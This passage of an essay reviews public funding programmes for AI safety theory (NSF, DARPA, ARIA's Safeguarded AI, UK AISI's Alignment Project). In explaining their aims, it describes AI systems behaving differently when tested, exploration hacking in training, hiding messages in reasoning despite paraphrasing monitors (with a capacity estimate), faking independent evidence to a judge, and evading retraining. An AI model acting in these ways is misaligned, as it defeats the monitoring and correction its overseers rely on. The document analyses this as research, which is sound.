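Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, apparently a quarter of the total. In a two-sentence public explanation, it described the projects as foundational research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems, but did not say why it had chosen to work through a science agency.

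In return, the partnership's terms allowed Open Philanthropy to observe NSF's review process, read the proposals, anonymous reviews and panel summaries, and see the grantees' later reports, but gave it no vote. NSF chose the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts for each proposal, and made the awards. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

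This arrangement would have addressed two concerns Daniel Dewey raised in 2017, recruitment and staff time. NSF could reach hundreds of university departments that had never dealt with Open Philanthropy, and it ran the competition itself. These are plausible reasons for the grant, but Open Philanthropy did not state them.

The $15 million from NSF was another possible benefit of the grant, but it may not all have been new spending on safety, because NSF might have funded some of the same researchers anyway. The grant also doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had become more confident in theory, because Open Philanthropy had no control over the balance between proof and experiment. Some of its money may have gone to projects with little theory, such as the University of Virginia's plan to stress-test the software of self-driving cars.

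### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) set out to test the hypothesis that mathematics, together with better measurement and modelling, could guarantee what generative AI systems can do. The programme sought theory teams led by experts in fields such as pure or applied mathematics, theoretical computer science or statistics. On its web page for the programme, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA explains that evaluators quiz AI systems as if they were people, with no reason to think the answers would hold up after even a simple rewording. It adds, "We want guarantees about generalization, and math is required for that."

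The first of the programme's three levels is about specific problems. DARPA suggested Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes, as one mathematical tool for this level. Suppose theorists can measure the distance between two questions and prove that a model's score changes by at most twice that distance. If the model scores 0.9 on one question, it must score at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 on any question within a distance of 0.1. But if they can only prove a limit of 20 times the distance, the guaranteed minimum is −1.1, which is useless because every possible score is above it.

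The second level is about classes of problems and their combinations. For example, a theorist might ask whether a model that can read dates and subtract numbers can also count the days between two dates. At the third level, theorists start with a class of problems and work out which kind of model suits it, ideally before anyone has trained one. DARPA's example was whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available language models, would do better at logical reasoning. DARPA listed scaling laws, information bounds, topology, algebraic geometry and optimal transport as possible approaches, and accepted any other that an applicant could defend.

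Theory teams had to validate their results empirically and write software that others could test. Separate evaluation teams would then check the predictions at scale, and no organisation could work on both kinds of team. For specific problems, a prediction had to come within 5% of the measured value. For example, if a model answered 80% of the test questions correctly, the theory should have predicted between 76% and 84%.

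This is a much better test than Open Philanthropy had when it reviewed MIRI. The theorists commit to a number, another team measures it, and a reader who cannot follow the proof can still see whether the number was right. The 5% rule also catches theorems that are correct but too weak to be useful, like the guaranteed score of −1.1. In terms of the option-value argument, the funder is likely to learn something from the first stage.

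However, a successful prediction would not prove the theory behind it. Researchers can often extend a curve of past results without understanding what causes it, and DARPA allowed such empirical scaling laws. The test also measures ordinary performance, so a model that fails disastrously once in a million uses would still be well within 5% of a prediction that it never fails. Even an exact forecast of what a model can do would not show whether it will do what people intend when it could do something else.

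DARPA did not state a total budget in its call. It gave the research institute SRI International a $1,768,725 contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a copy of a federal award notice. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports a $3.7 million contract for Kitware, a software company, to build tools that check the theory teams' predictions. Kitware says the programme has many teams, so these two contracts are probably only a small part of the programme's cost.

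Early output has been modest. In 2025, Kitware had a paper on "evaluation cards" accepted at a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The cards record the claims and constraints attached to an AI system before anyone tests it. They are useful for holding theorists to their predictions, but they are not a guarantee. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the abstract of a 2026 keynote on the programme, Shafto still called evaluation "almost exclusively empirical" and promised to highlight "promising avenues". The programme has two 18-month phases. If the first began when DARPA awarded SRI's contract, its final evaluation would fall in about November 2026.

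### Which theory fits the rules

Neither agency excluded decision theory or idealised agents by name. Their requirements for validation did most of the excluding.

| Research | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Eligible; NSF listed it among suitable techniques | Eligible if it helps predict a model's performance |
| Statistical bounds | Eligible | Eligible, and central to the programme |
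| Learning theory | Eligible if it supports a safety claim | Eligible, and central to the programme |
| Debate and other scalable oversight | Possible, with tests on trained systems | Unlikely, unless it predicts what a model can do |
| Logical uncertainty, decision theory and idealised agents | Very unlikely without a working learned system | Very unlikely without predictions about real models |

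The subject of the mathematics mattered more than its type. Vanessa Kosoy's agenda uses learning theory, which both agencies welcomed, but applies it largely to idealised agents that nobody can put through DARPA's tests. Logical induction has a similar problem because its main guarantees concern what a reasoner will believe after unlimited computation. A theorist could adapt it by testing whether a simple trading strategy can profit from the probabilities a language model assigns to unproved mathematical claims. That might make a good DARPA proposal, but it would study an existing model, whereas MIRI wanted to know how an ideal reasoner should work.

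Nate Soares had hoped that basic research would change which kind of advanced AI people built first. A funding call that requires tests on current models can't support that hope, because it is limited to the present kind of AI. The rules are sensible for an agency that wants to deploy such systems safely, but they are likely to exclude any theory that would pay off only with a different kind of system, however good the theory is.

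The calls are therefore poor evidence that agent foundations is bad research. Nonprofit research laboratories could apply to NSF, so MIRI's position outside academia would not necessarily have excluded it. But NSF keeps its reviews confidential, and outsiders cannot tell whether any agent-foundations researchers applied. NSF did want to prevent one failure that worries these researchers, in which a system is "competently achieving unintended objectives". It was willing to fund theory about this problem if the researchers could connect it to a system they could test.

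### Federal calls in 2025 and 2026

NSF has archived the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, whose second and last deadline was in January 2024. Theorists can still apply to NSF programmes that are not specifically about safety. *Artificial Intelligence, Formal Methods, and Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) set deadlines up to February 2026, and *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)* was still listed as active in June 2026.

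The main new federal initiative on AI assurance is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF run with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The agencies drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. They justify the spending by arguing that private industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff.

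AI Forge has no separate strand for theory, but several of its challenges call for theoretical work. DARPA wants "provably secure-by-construction sandboxes" to contain AI agents, and ways to bound how much corrupted training data can affect a model. (In 2023, NSF had ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries.) One control challenge covers systems that learn a goal that works in training but fails in a new situation, a central problem in alignment. But for AI control overall, DARPA asks for "strong, verifiable evidence" of reliable behaviour, which good experiments can provide.

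Theory may be most useful for another of DARPA's aims, estimating the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. Testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses. Those trials would not be enough if the system could recognise a test and behave differently, a problem DARPA acknowledges. Theorists could reduce the number of trials needed by proving something about how failures arise, but they would have to show that the proof's assumptions held for the real system.

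Theorists would also have to work quickly. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a summary of the agencies' request for information from universities, lists $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to one year. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a government release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, puts AI Forge at $40 million, enough for 13 to 53 projects of that size. NSF had allowed three or four years, and AIQ's two phases add up to three. Theorists took five years to get from the first debate paper to a protocol in which the honest side needs only a practical amount of computation. Under AI Forge, they would have to divide such a problem into pieces that each produced something testable within a year.

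## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Both American agencies wanted theory about systems that already exist. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that Parliament created to fund technological breakthroughs, funded theory about a kind of AI system that nobody had built. Like DARPA, it gives each programme director wide freedom to choose projects that serve one technical idea. In 2024 it put £59 million over four years into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on an idea of David Dalrymple, a software engineer and the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The programme is the clearest example of a public funder betting on the guarantee argument.

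### How the gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the programme's thesis. Instead of tests on a finite list of questions, he wanted a bound on risk that would hold across an infinite family of situations. If C is any starting condition in the family, the bound is

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every C,

where p is a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only after checking a proof that the system stays within this bound.

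Balancing an electricity grid was one of Dalrymple's examples. Suppose, with imaginary numbers, that an AI system plans the next half-hour on a national grid. It proposes to keep 30 gas and nuclear stations ready, with a combined capacity of 28.5 gigawatts (GW). The gatekeeper needs the following:

- A world model of the grid. Demand will be at most 32 GW, and wind farms will supply at least 5 GW. None of the 30 stations produces more than 1.2 GW. Each has at most a 1 in 3,000 chance of breaking down, independently of the others.
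- A safety specification. The chance that supply falls short of demand must be below 1 in 10,000.
- A proof certificate, which is an argument that a computer can check. The stations have to supply at most 32 − 5 = 27 GW, so the plan leaves 28.5 − 27 = 1.5 GW to spare. One breakdown removes at most 1.2 GW, so a shortage requires at least two. The 30 stations form 435 pairs, and both stations in a given pair fail with a probability of at most (1/3,000)². The chance of a shortage is therefore at most 435/9,000,000, which is less than 1 in 20,000.

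This model contains two kinds of uncertainty. It assigns probabilities to breakdowns but only limits to demand and wind, because the modeller may not know how likely each value is. Dalrymple wanted a mathematical language that could combine the two kinds and also connect models from different sciences, since a lockdown during an epidemic, for instance, changes the demand for electricity. Existing languages handle parts of this. Differential equations, for example, describe physical processes, and Markov processes describe random changes of state. The programme's theorists were to unify these languages.

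Finding a proof can be hard even when checking it is easy. Dalrymple therefore hoped that an AI system too dangerous to deploy directly could search for plans and proofs inside a secure box, while weaker AI systems helped people write the world model and specification. People would have to trust the world model, the specification and a small proof checker, but not the AI in the box. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a later call for proposals, described certificates that would show a solution to be unique as well as correct. This would presumably stop the boxed AI from exploiting a choice between several valid plans.

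Some AI controllers are too complicated for anyone to prove much about them, so Dalrymple suggested pairing them with a simpler backup controller. Before each action, the gatekeeper would check that the backup could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check failed or took too long, the backup would take over.

He divided the work into three technical areas, each of which was supposed to refute a common reason for dismissing the idea.

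| Technical area | Claim to refute | Planned work | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A modelling language, proof checker and user interface | Expanded and renamed "Tooling" |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification could not compete economically | AI models that write world models, search for proofs and train controllers | Cancelled in 2025 |
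| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | Trials in fields such as energy and clinical trials | Moved towards cybersecurity in 2026 |

### ARIA's three tests

ARIA looks for programmes that would change what people think is possible or valuable, could bring massive social and economic returns, and are unlikely to succeed without its help.

Safeguarded AI had a good case that it would change minds, bring large returns and need ARIA's help. Most researchers thought quantitative guarantees were either impossible or impractical, so a working demonstration would change minds. ARIA pointed out that balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion in 2022–23, so saving even 1% would be worth £70 million a year. By requiring that its help be necessary, ARIA turned the argument for funding neglected research into a rule. Dalrymple wrote that very little research was going into such guarantees,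 even compared with AI safety as a whole. But much of this neglect was due to researchers' belief that the goal was impossible, and they might have been right.

Dalrymple's largest hope was that scientists around the world would agree that gatekeepers could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, provide more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Competing developers or countries would then have a reason to accept the restriction together. He illustrated this with a two-player game. The table shows one player's expected payoff, where 0 means a catastrophe and 1 means winning the race with unconstrained AI and no accident.

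| | The other player uses safeguarded AI | The other player uses unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| This player uses safeguarded AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| This player uses unconstrained AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other. If both use safeguarded AI, a player who switches alone lowers their payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. If both use unconstrained AI, switching alone lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08, so they need some way to switch together.

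The result depends heavily on how dangerous the players consider unconstrained AI. Dalrymple assumed a 50% chance of catastrophe if unconstrained AI won the race and 0.6% if safeguarded AI did. He chose 50% as the least confident assumption. If the first figure is below about 34% and his other numbers stay the same, a player gains by abandoning safeguarded AI even when the other keeps to it. A successful demonstration would therefore not have been enough by itself, because the competitors also had to be nearly as worried as Dalrymple.

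### The theory strand

ARIA funded theory first because most of the programme's thesis depended on whether the theorists could make progress. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It eventually funded 22 projects, which are listed without amounts on its page about the programme's researchers, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. If the projects used the full £3.5 million, the average award was about £159,000, and the theory strand's first year took 6% of the programme's budget. ARIA estimated that a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, would cost another £1.9 million.

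Applicants had to identify one "plausibly critical" part of the problem, compare two or three ways of attacking it, and define success precisely enough that someone could in principle encode the criteria in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One example ARIA gave of success was a proof that a mathematical construction had three properties. Applicants also had to explain how the project differed from what they would have studied without ARIA's money, which applied the neglect argument to each project.

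These rules suited theorists far better than DARPA's 5% test. ARIA required no experiments, and researchers could change problems if the first one proved badly framed. But a theorist can meet a mathematical criterion they chose themselves without producing anything useful.

ARIA tried to measure usefulness through a confidential survey, in which researchers would report twice a year whose results they were using and how well people collaborated. ARIA wanted the answers to approximate each person's Shapley value, a game theory measure of how much someone adds to a team, averaged over every order in which the team could have formed. If a modelling language and a proof method are worth 10 together but nothing separately, the first to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 10, so each has a value of 5. The measure therefore rewards theorists whose work fits together, which matters when the goal is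 a common language. But the survey has the same weakness as the Long-Term Future Fund's references from MIRI, because the raters share the framework they are rating. ARIA partly allowed for this by also considering whether people outside the programme were excited about the work.

The theorists were ultimately to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the language, with one lead author. ARIA hoped it might become as important as Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of data, on which engineers later built the database language SQL. This is a version of the conceptual-payoff argument, since a good representation of uncertain knowledge could help people model the climate or assess insurance risks even if it never made an AI system safe.

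Most of the grantees were academics working on logic, programming languages or category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine. One was Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A few had links to alignment philanthropy. Vanessa Kosoy received funding through ALTER for her learning-theoretic agenda, and David Jaz Myers worked at the British branch of the Topos Institute.

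Kosoy's inclusion makes sense given the mathematics in Dalrymple's thesis. Dalrymple wanted to combine probabilities with uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to, and he cited a structure that theorists of computation had developed for this purpose. He noted that Kosoy and Alexander Appel had independently found nearly the same structure while thinking only about AI safety. This is better evidence of a conceptual payoff from agent foundations than an insider's praise, because people with other aims also found the idea useful. It also weakens the neglect argument for that particular result, since other researchers found it without alignment funding.

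By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked Kosoy's project and at least six others as closed, while at least eleven, including Abate's and Myers's, were still active. A closed project has not necessarily failed, because ARIA had committed money only until September 2025. ARIA has since also backed alignment theory by joining the coalition behind UK AISI's Alignment Project.

### What a proof about a model can guarantee

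Critics mostly accepted the logic of gatekeepers but questioned whether anyone could supply the world models. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He thought that even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate enough models and data about starting conditions to prove strong guarantees.

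The proof in the grid example assumes that stations break down independently. If storms knock out two large stations together once in every 5,000 half-hours, shortages could happen twice as often as the specification allows, even though each step of the proof still follows from the model.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* who worked with Dalrymple at ARIA, answered this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a world model has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it need not be exact. For example, a modeller can claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing what it will be. A cautious grid model could likewise allow for a storm that disables any two stations. For the guarantee to cover that storm, the plan would need at least 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 GW of reserve instead of 1.5 GW.

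But a model can also be too cautious to be useful. If it allows for any number of simultaneous breakdowns, no plan passes the gatekeeper. The main disagreement is over whether models of complicated systems can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to permit anything worthwhile. One reader, apparently the critic Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commented under Ammann's reply that the claim was "risible" and called the approach "vaporware". He had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted and had turned down an offer of co-authorship. Another reader thought "vaporware" was unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that would test it.

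Ammann's plan also includes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if the data stop matching the model. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless if its advocates really believed they had a guarantee. This seems too harsh. The proof holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring is a sensible way to check that. But this condition does mean that "guarantee" overstates what the method can deliver, especially when an accident is the first sign that the model is wrong.

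Dickson had written that advocates expected proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe, a reader who defended the approach, pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that limit the probability of harm. The grid specification is of this kind, but the figure of 1 in 20,000 describes the modelled grid and is not a measured accident rate.

The approach is much less convincing for AI systems that talk to people. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The reader also asked how much economically valuable work would be left if the answer was to use such systems only for formally verifiable tasks. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications exclude many of the hard cases. He wanted problems that scientists already understood in principle, could measure in detail, and could predict without the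 result depending too heavily on tiny differences in starting conditions.

Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates discuss feasibility for such well-understood systems but argue for the work's importance by pointing to advanced AI in general. ARIA's programme had this gap from the beginning. Dalrymple planned to demonstrate the method in at least one narrow field, but ARIA described its most ambitious goal as a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. Success with a power grid would be little evidence that the larger model was possible.

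Advocates of formal verification often try to keep a proof feasible by narrowing what it covers. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk, Hatfield-Dodds said that one set of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that he had never suggested proving which DNA sequences were harmless to people. In his proposal, a safety board would list permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesiser could make nothing else. Engineers might well be able to prove that, but the board would still have to judge which sequences were harmless without a proof.

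Ammann argued that the method deserved serious investment as part of a portfolio, without claiming that it was certain to succeed or would remove every risk from AI. The objections do not defeat that modest claim, but they suggest spending the money first where people can write accurate models. Hatfield-Dodds himself identified formally verified software as one such area. He broadly favoured using AI to write it, although he did not consider this a substitute for work on AI safety. ARIA later made verified software the centre of the programme.

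### The change of November 2025

In April 2025, ARIA announced that it would give £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to a single nonprofit for the machine-learning work. Up to five teams would first share £1 million and spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Because the technology could be misused, applicants had to plan for unusually strong security and governance. ARIA warned that it might fund nobody. Applications were due by 1 October.

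ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November, explains why ARIA never made the award. Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected at the time, and measurements by METR confirmed the trend. The winning team would have trained AI systems to write world models and find proofs, but Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to soon acquire many of these abilities without ARIA's help.

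Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not considered this possible so close to the application deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

In effect, the machine-learning phase no longer met ARIA's requirement that the result be unlikely without ARIA's support. The two-stage competition also provided the benefit described in the option-value argument, because ARIA could stop after a small first payment, although applicants had prepared extensively for an award they could no longer win. Few funders abandon their largest planned grant because of new evidence, and Open Philanthropy's published record on MIRI contains no comparable decision.

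ARIA moved the £18 million to tools because better AI systems could do more with a modelling language and a proof checker. This automation argument raised the value of theory and software at ARIA and lowered that of machine-learning research. Not all of the £18 million was new money for mathematicians, because tooling includes databases and user interfaces as well as theory.

Dalrymple also thought AI companies might use the tools to train future models. A model in training can learn to exploit gaps in a set of tests, but a proof checker is much harder to exploit. He called this "a win-win", since companies would get better models and the tools would become more useful. It would also mean using public money to support the rapid AI progress that had just disrupted his plans.

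Some time after the interview, ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, explains that the programme had partly relied on the possibility that companies would not make dangerous AI openly available. A gatekeeper that released only solutions that had passed the checks would then have given companies a safer way to sell the AI's abilities. ARIA considered this hypothesis false once companies offered increasingly capable models to the public.

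Projects from the first round continued. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

### What the guarantee now covers

Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became the programme's technical adviser. In May 2026 she published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which kept most of the mathematics. The programme is still developing a common language for different kinds of models, together with specifications and certificates that a computer can check. A specification can still limit the probability that an AI system causes harm that would not have happened if the system had done nothing. The language's scope still includes neural networks and backup controllers.

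The largest loss was Dalrymple's political goal. Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. In Dalrymple's game, a player who adopted safeguarded AI alone did badly. By contrast, a power company benefits from secure software whatever other countries or AI developers do. The new goal is much easier to pursue, but achieving it would no longer give anyone a strong reason to stop using unconstrained AI.

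Ammann's first target is cybersecurity, and her precedent for it is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). HACMS used formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, later became ARIA's chief executive, after ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning phase under her predecessor.

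HACMS is strong evidence that proofs can make real software safer. It is much weaker evidence against Dickson's objection, because engineers can describe what a program does far more completely than they can describe a disease or a person. Its methods also scaled badly, because larger programs took too much work to verify. Ammann is betting that AI can remove that obstacle.

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send messages over the internet that once travelled through dedicated wires, and a firewall could protect those connections. ARIA's current funding call, *Safeguarded AI*, offers money to teams that build such components with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. This test is much tougher than the one ARIA set its theorists,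 and it provides the kind of evidence that the reader who complained of vaporware wanted.

The guarantee now applies mainly to software and infrastructure. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted to bound the harm from an AI system controlling something like a grid. The bound would have covered the behaviour of the system that people actually used, though he never proposed to prove that the powerful contained model was itself safe. A proof about a firewall holds even if a hostile AI wrote the code, provided that the specification is right, but it does not limit what the same AI does elsewhere. For example, the AI could expose the grid by persuading an engineer to turn the firewall off, and the proof would still be valid.

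Some readers of Ammann's earlier reply thought that this kind of work still belonged in AI safety. Secure computers would make it harder for a hostile state to steal a powerful model, and could help developers contain one they did not trust. These benefits are real and may arrive sooner than a theory of aligned AI, but they are reasons to fund computer security, which has many other funders. ARIA can therefore argue less strongly than in 2024 that the work would not happen without its support, unless it concentrates on proofs too ambitious for commercial firms.

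Guarantees about an AI system's own behaviour remain a later goal. Ammann still hopes to certify automated controllers for energy, transport and medical devices. These would be narrow systems, and certifying one would not show that a general-purpose AI agent does what people intend.

The programme also depends on alignment research that it does not do. As AI systems write more of the proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which AI systems will also help write. A checker can catch a false proof, but not a specification that leaves out something important. Ammann lists as an open question how much help ARIA can get from AI agents, since this depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She also asks whether ARIA should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

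Safeguarded AI is due to finish at the end of 2027. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all its money for tooling but not all its money for applications. Under its April 2025 timetable, the theorists would hand over a full definition of the language in September 2026, and engineers would finish the software about a year later. That would leave roughly four months to use the complete tools within the programme. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after it ends. By the end of 2027, ARIA may have good evidence about verified software, but probably very little about whether the same mathematics can make advanced AI safe.

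## The UK Alignment Project

ARIA built its programme around one director's idea. UK AISI took almost the opposite approach in July 2025, when it opened the Alignment Project to researchers in any field that might help with alignment. The fund began with £15 million, or about $20 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year at about $12 million. (Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.)

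Applicants could work on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, or on how to design systems that do not try. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a mathematician or economist can quickly find a familiar subject.

The organisers were looking for underrated areas, but they wrote in more detail about those they or their collaborators had worked on. They warned applicants not to read the level of detail as a ranking. The section on complexity theory lists ten open problems about debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, had helped invent. The organisers may well have been right that others neglected these problems, but people tend to think their own speciality deserves more attention.

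### How theory fits into a safety case

UK AISI's alignment team plans its research around safety cases. In its research agenda, UK AISI argues that developers will need a theoretical argument for why an alignment method works, experiments to show that the theory holds for real models, and engineering to make the method efficient. Each depends on the others, so a proof about a supervision method is useless if nobody can run the method efficiently. The team thinks researchers often cannot see these connections, so they choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and leave gaps elsewhere. It therefore sketches the whole safety case first and then looks for gaps.

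Its main sketch is about debate. A developer who trained an AI system through debate would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the players play it well.
3. The system will behave similarly after deployment.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough to make the system safe.

Complexity theorists can contribute most to the second claim, but their theorems are of little use if the first is false. A system might deliberately avoid its best arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The theorems describe a game in equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and a system that holds back may never reach that point. UK AISI suggests training a model to hack exploration on purpose and then looking for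 ways to prevent it. This would test one of the theory's assumptions on an existing model.

The team admits it is far from a complete safety case. It expects the older forms of debate to fail because of obfuscated arguments, which are too tangled for an honest debater to refute. It also thinks full formal verification is probably too hard and tests on current models are too weak on their own. Two of the fund's outside advisers put more weight on proof. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, wrote in support of the fund that provable guarantees suit a problem whose solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". A method that works in ordinary use might still fail if a capable system searches for flaws in its own supervision. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at Berkeley, made a similar point about deliberate attacks, according to UK AISI.

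The plan's main attraction for a funder is that it produces small, well-defined problems. The team says that researchers can solve most of them without understanding the whole safety case, and that the existing problems alone could support ten times as many alignment theorists. A complexity theorist who has never thought about alignment can prove one of these theorems, and another can check the proof. But neither can easily tell whether the theorem matters, because that depends on whether UK AISI got the safety case right.

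If debate does not work, some of these theorems will lose most of their value. One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to succeed, but still thought it had led the team to broadly useful problems. The same reader doubted that theorists could define every important concept first and apply it later, and asked what error would not count as systematic given a detailed enough model of human judges.

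The team responded by assuming less about the judges. If humans are wrong on a small fraction of questions, and nobody knows which ones, the debate can include a check on whether those errors could change the final answer. For example, suppose the answer depends on a majority of 100 human judgements, of which up to five may be wrong. A result of 70 to 30 is safe, because the correct count is at worst 65 to 35. But three errors could reverse a result of 52 to 48, so the system should report that it is uncertain. This is an improvement, but somebody still has to justify the limit of five.

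### Hidden messages and shared sources

The first payoff UK AISI hopes for is proven limits on what AI systems can hide, reveal or prove about their own behaviour. According to UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, proofs that something is impossible would also help, because researchers would learn from them which kinds of monitoring to abandon.

One suggested problem is steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. Developers can watch for bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but this fails if the model can hide its real plans there. One defence is to have another model paraphrase the text. Suppose a model writes a long document and can choose freely between two equally good words at 1,000 points. If it uses each choice to encode a 0 or a 1, it can hide 1,000 bits. A paraphraser that makes every choice again at random destroys the whole message.

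Now suppose that the paraphraser remakes only half of the choices, picked at random. Half of the new choices will match the old ones by luck, so each hidden bit comes out wrong with probability 1/4. By Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, each choice can then still carry about

1 + ¼ log₂ ¼ + ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.19 bits.

The document can therefore carry about 190 bits in spite of the paraphrasing, which is enough for a message of more than 35 letters.

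UK AISI wants theorists to prove bounds like this for real defences, which could establish how much developers need to worry about hidden messages. Real text is harder to analyse because a model could also hide a message in its choice of examples or the order of its arguments, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve both. But the strongest known ways of hiding messages usually need longer chains of computation than a language model performs internally, so models may be unable to learn them.

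UK AISI wants to learn from complexity theory when a weaker supervisor can rely on a stronger AI system, when this is provably impossible, and how large the remaining error can be. One of the problems it poses concerns prover-estimator debate, the newest form of debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. This is meant to prevent obfuscated arguments, but the theory requires some claims to rest on several independent pieces of evidence.

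An invented example shows why independence matters. A judge thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. An AI system presents five pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the pieces are independent, the odds become 3⁵ to 9, or 243 to 9, and the judge should be about 96% confident. If all five come from the same source, the odds are only 3 to 9, and the judge should be 25% confident. A dishonest system would try to make evidence from one source look independent.

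Theorists need a definition of independence that is strong enough to support the proof but weak enough to hold in real arguments. UK AISI also asks how to test whether independence holds for a particular topic. Adding more human judges may not help, because people tend to share the same biases.

### Contracts and traps

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* offers a different payoff: finding rules and incentives that lead strategic AI systems to behave well, even if they have abilities that nobody anticipated. It starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. He showed that an employer who does not know everything a worker can do gets the best guarantee from a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of the output.

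Suppose the employer knows of one way to do the job, which produces 100 and costs the worker 25 in effort. If the worker gets half of the output, this method leaves them with 50 − 25 = 25. They may know other methods, but will use one only if it leaves them with at least 25. The worker's half of the expected output must therefore be at least 25, and so must the employer's half. The employer can be sure of this without knowing what the other methods are.

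The guarantee no longer holds if the worker can cause serious damage. Suppose one hidden method takes no effort and is equally likely to produce a gain of 200, which the two split evenly, or a loss of 1,000, which the employer bears alone. The worker expects 0.5 × 100 = 50 and will choose this method, but the employer expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450. An AI system may well have such options, so UK AISI asks for the best arrangement when making harm less likely also makes the system less useful.

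The comparison between an AI system and a worker is imperfect because a developer can retrain a system and change its goals, which no employer can do to a worker. UK AISI treats this as a further problem for economists, because a system that has information about the retraining may behave differently to avoid it.

UK AISI expects learning theory to provide warning signs of failure, proofs of what learning cannot do, and better training algorithms. One of its suggested problems concerns traps, mistakes that a learner cannot undo. Theorists often judge a learner by its regret, the reward it loses because it did not know the best strategy from the start. If regret grows with the square root of time, a learner loses about 100 units of reward over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and this average keeps falling as the learner takes more steps.

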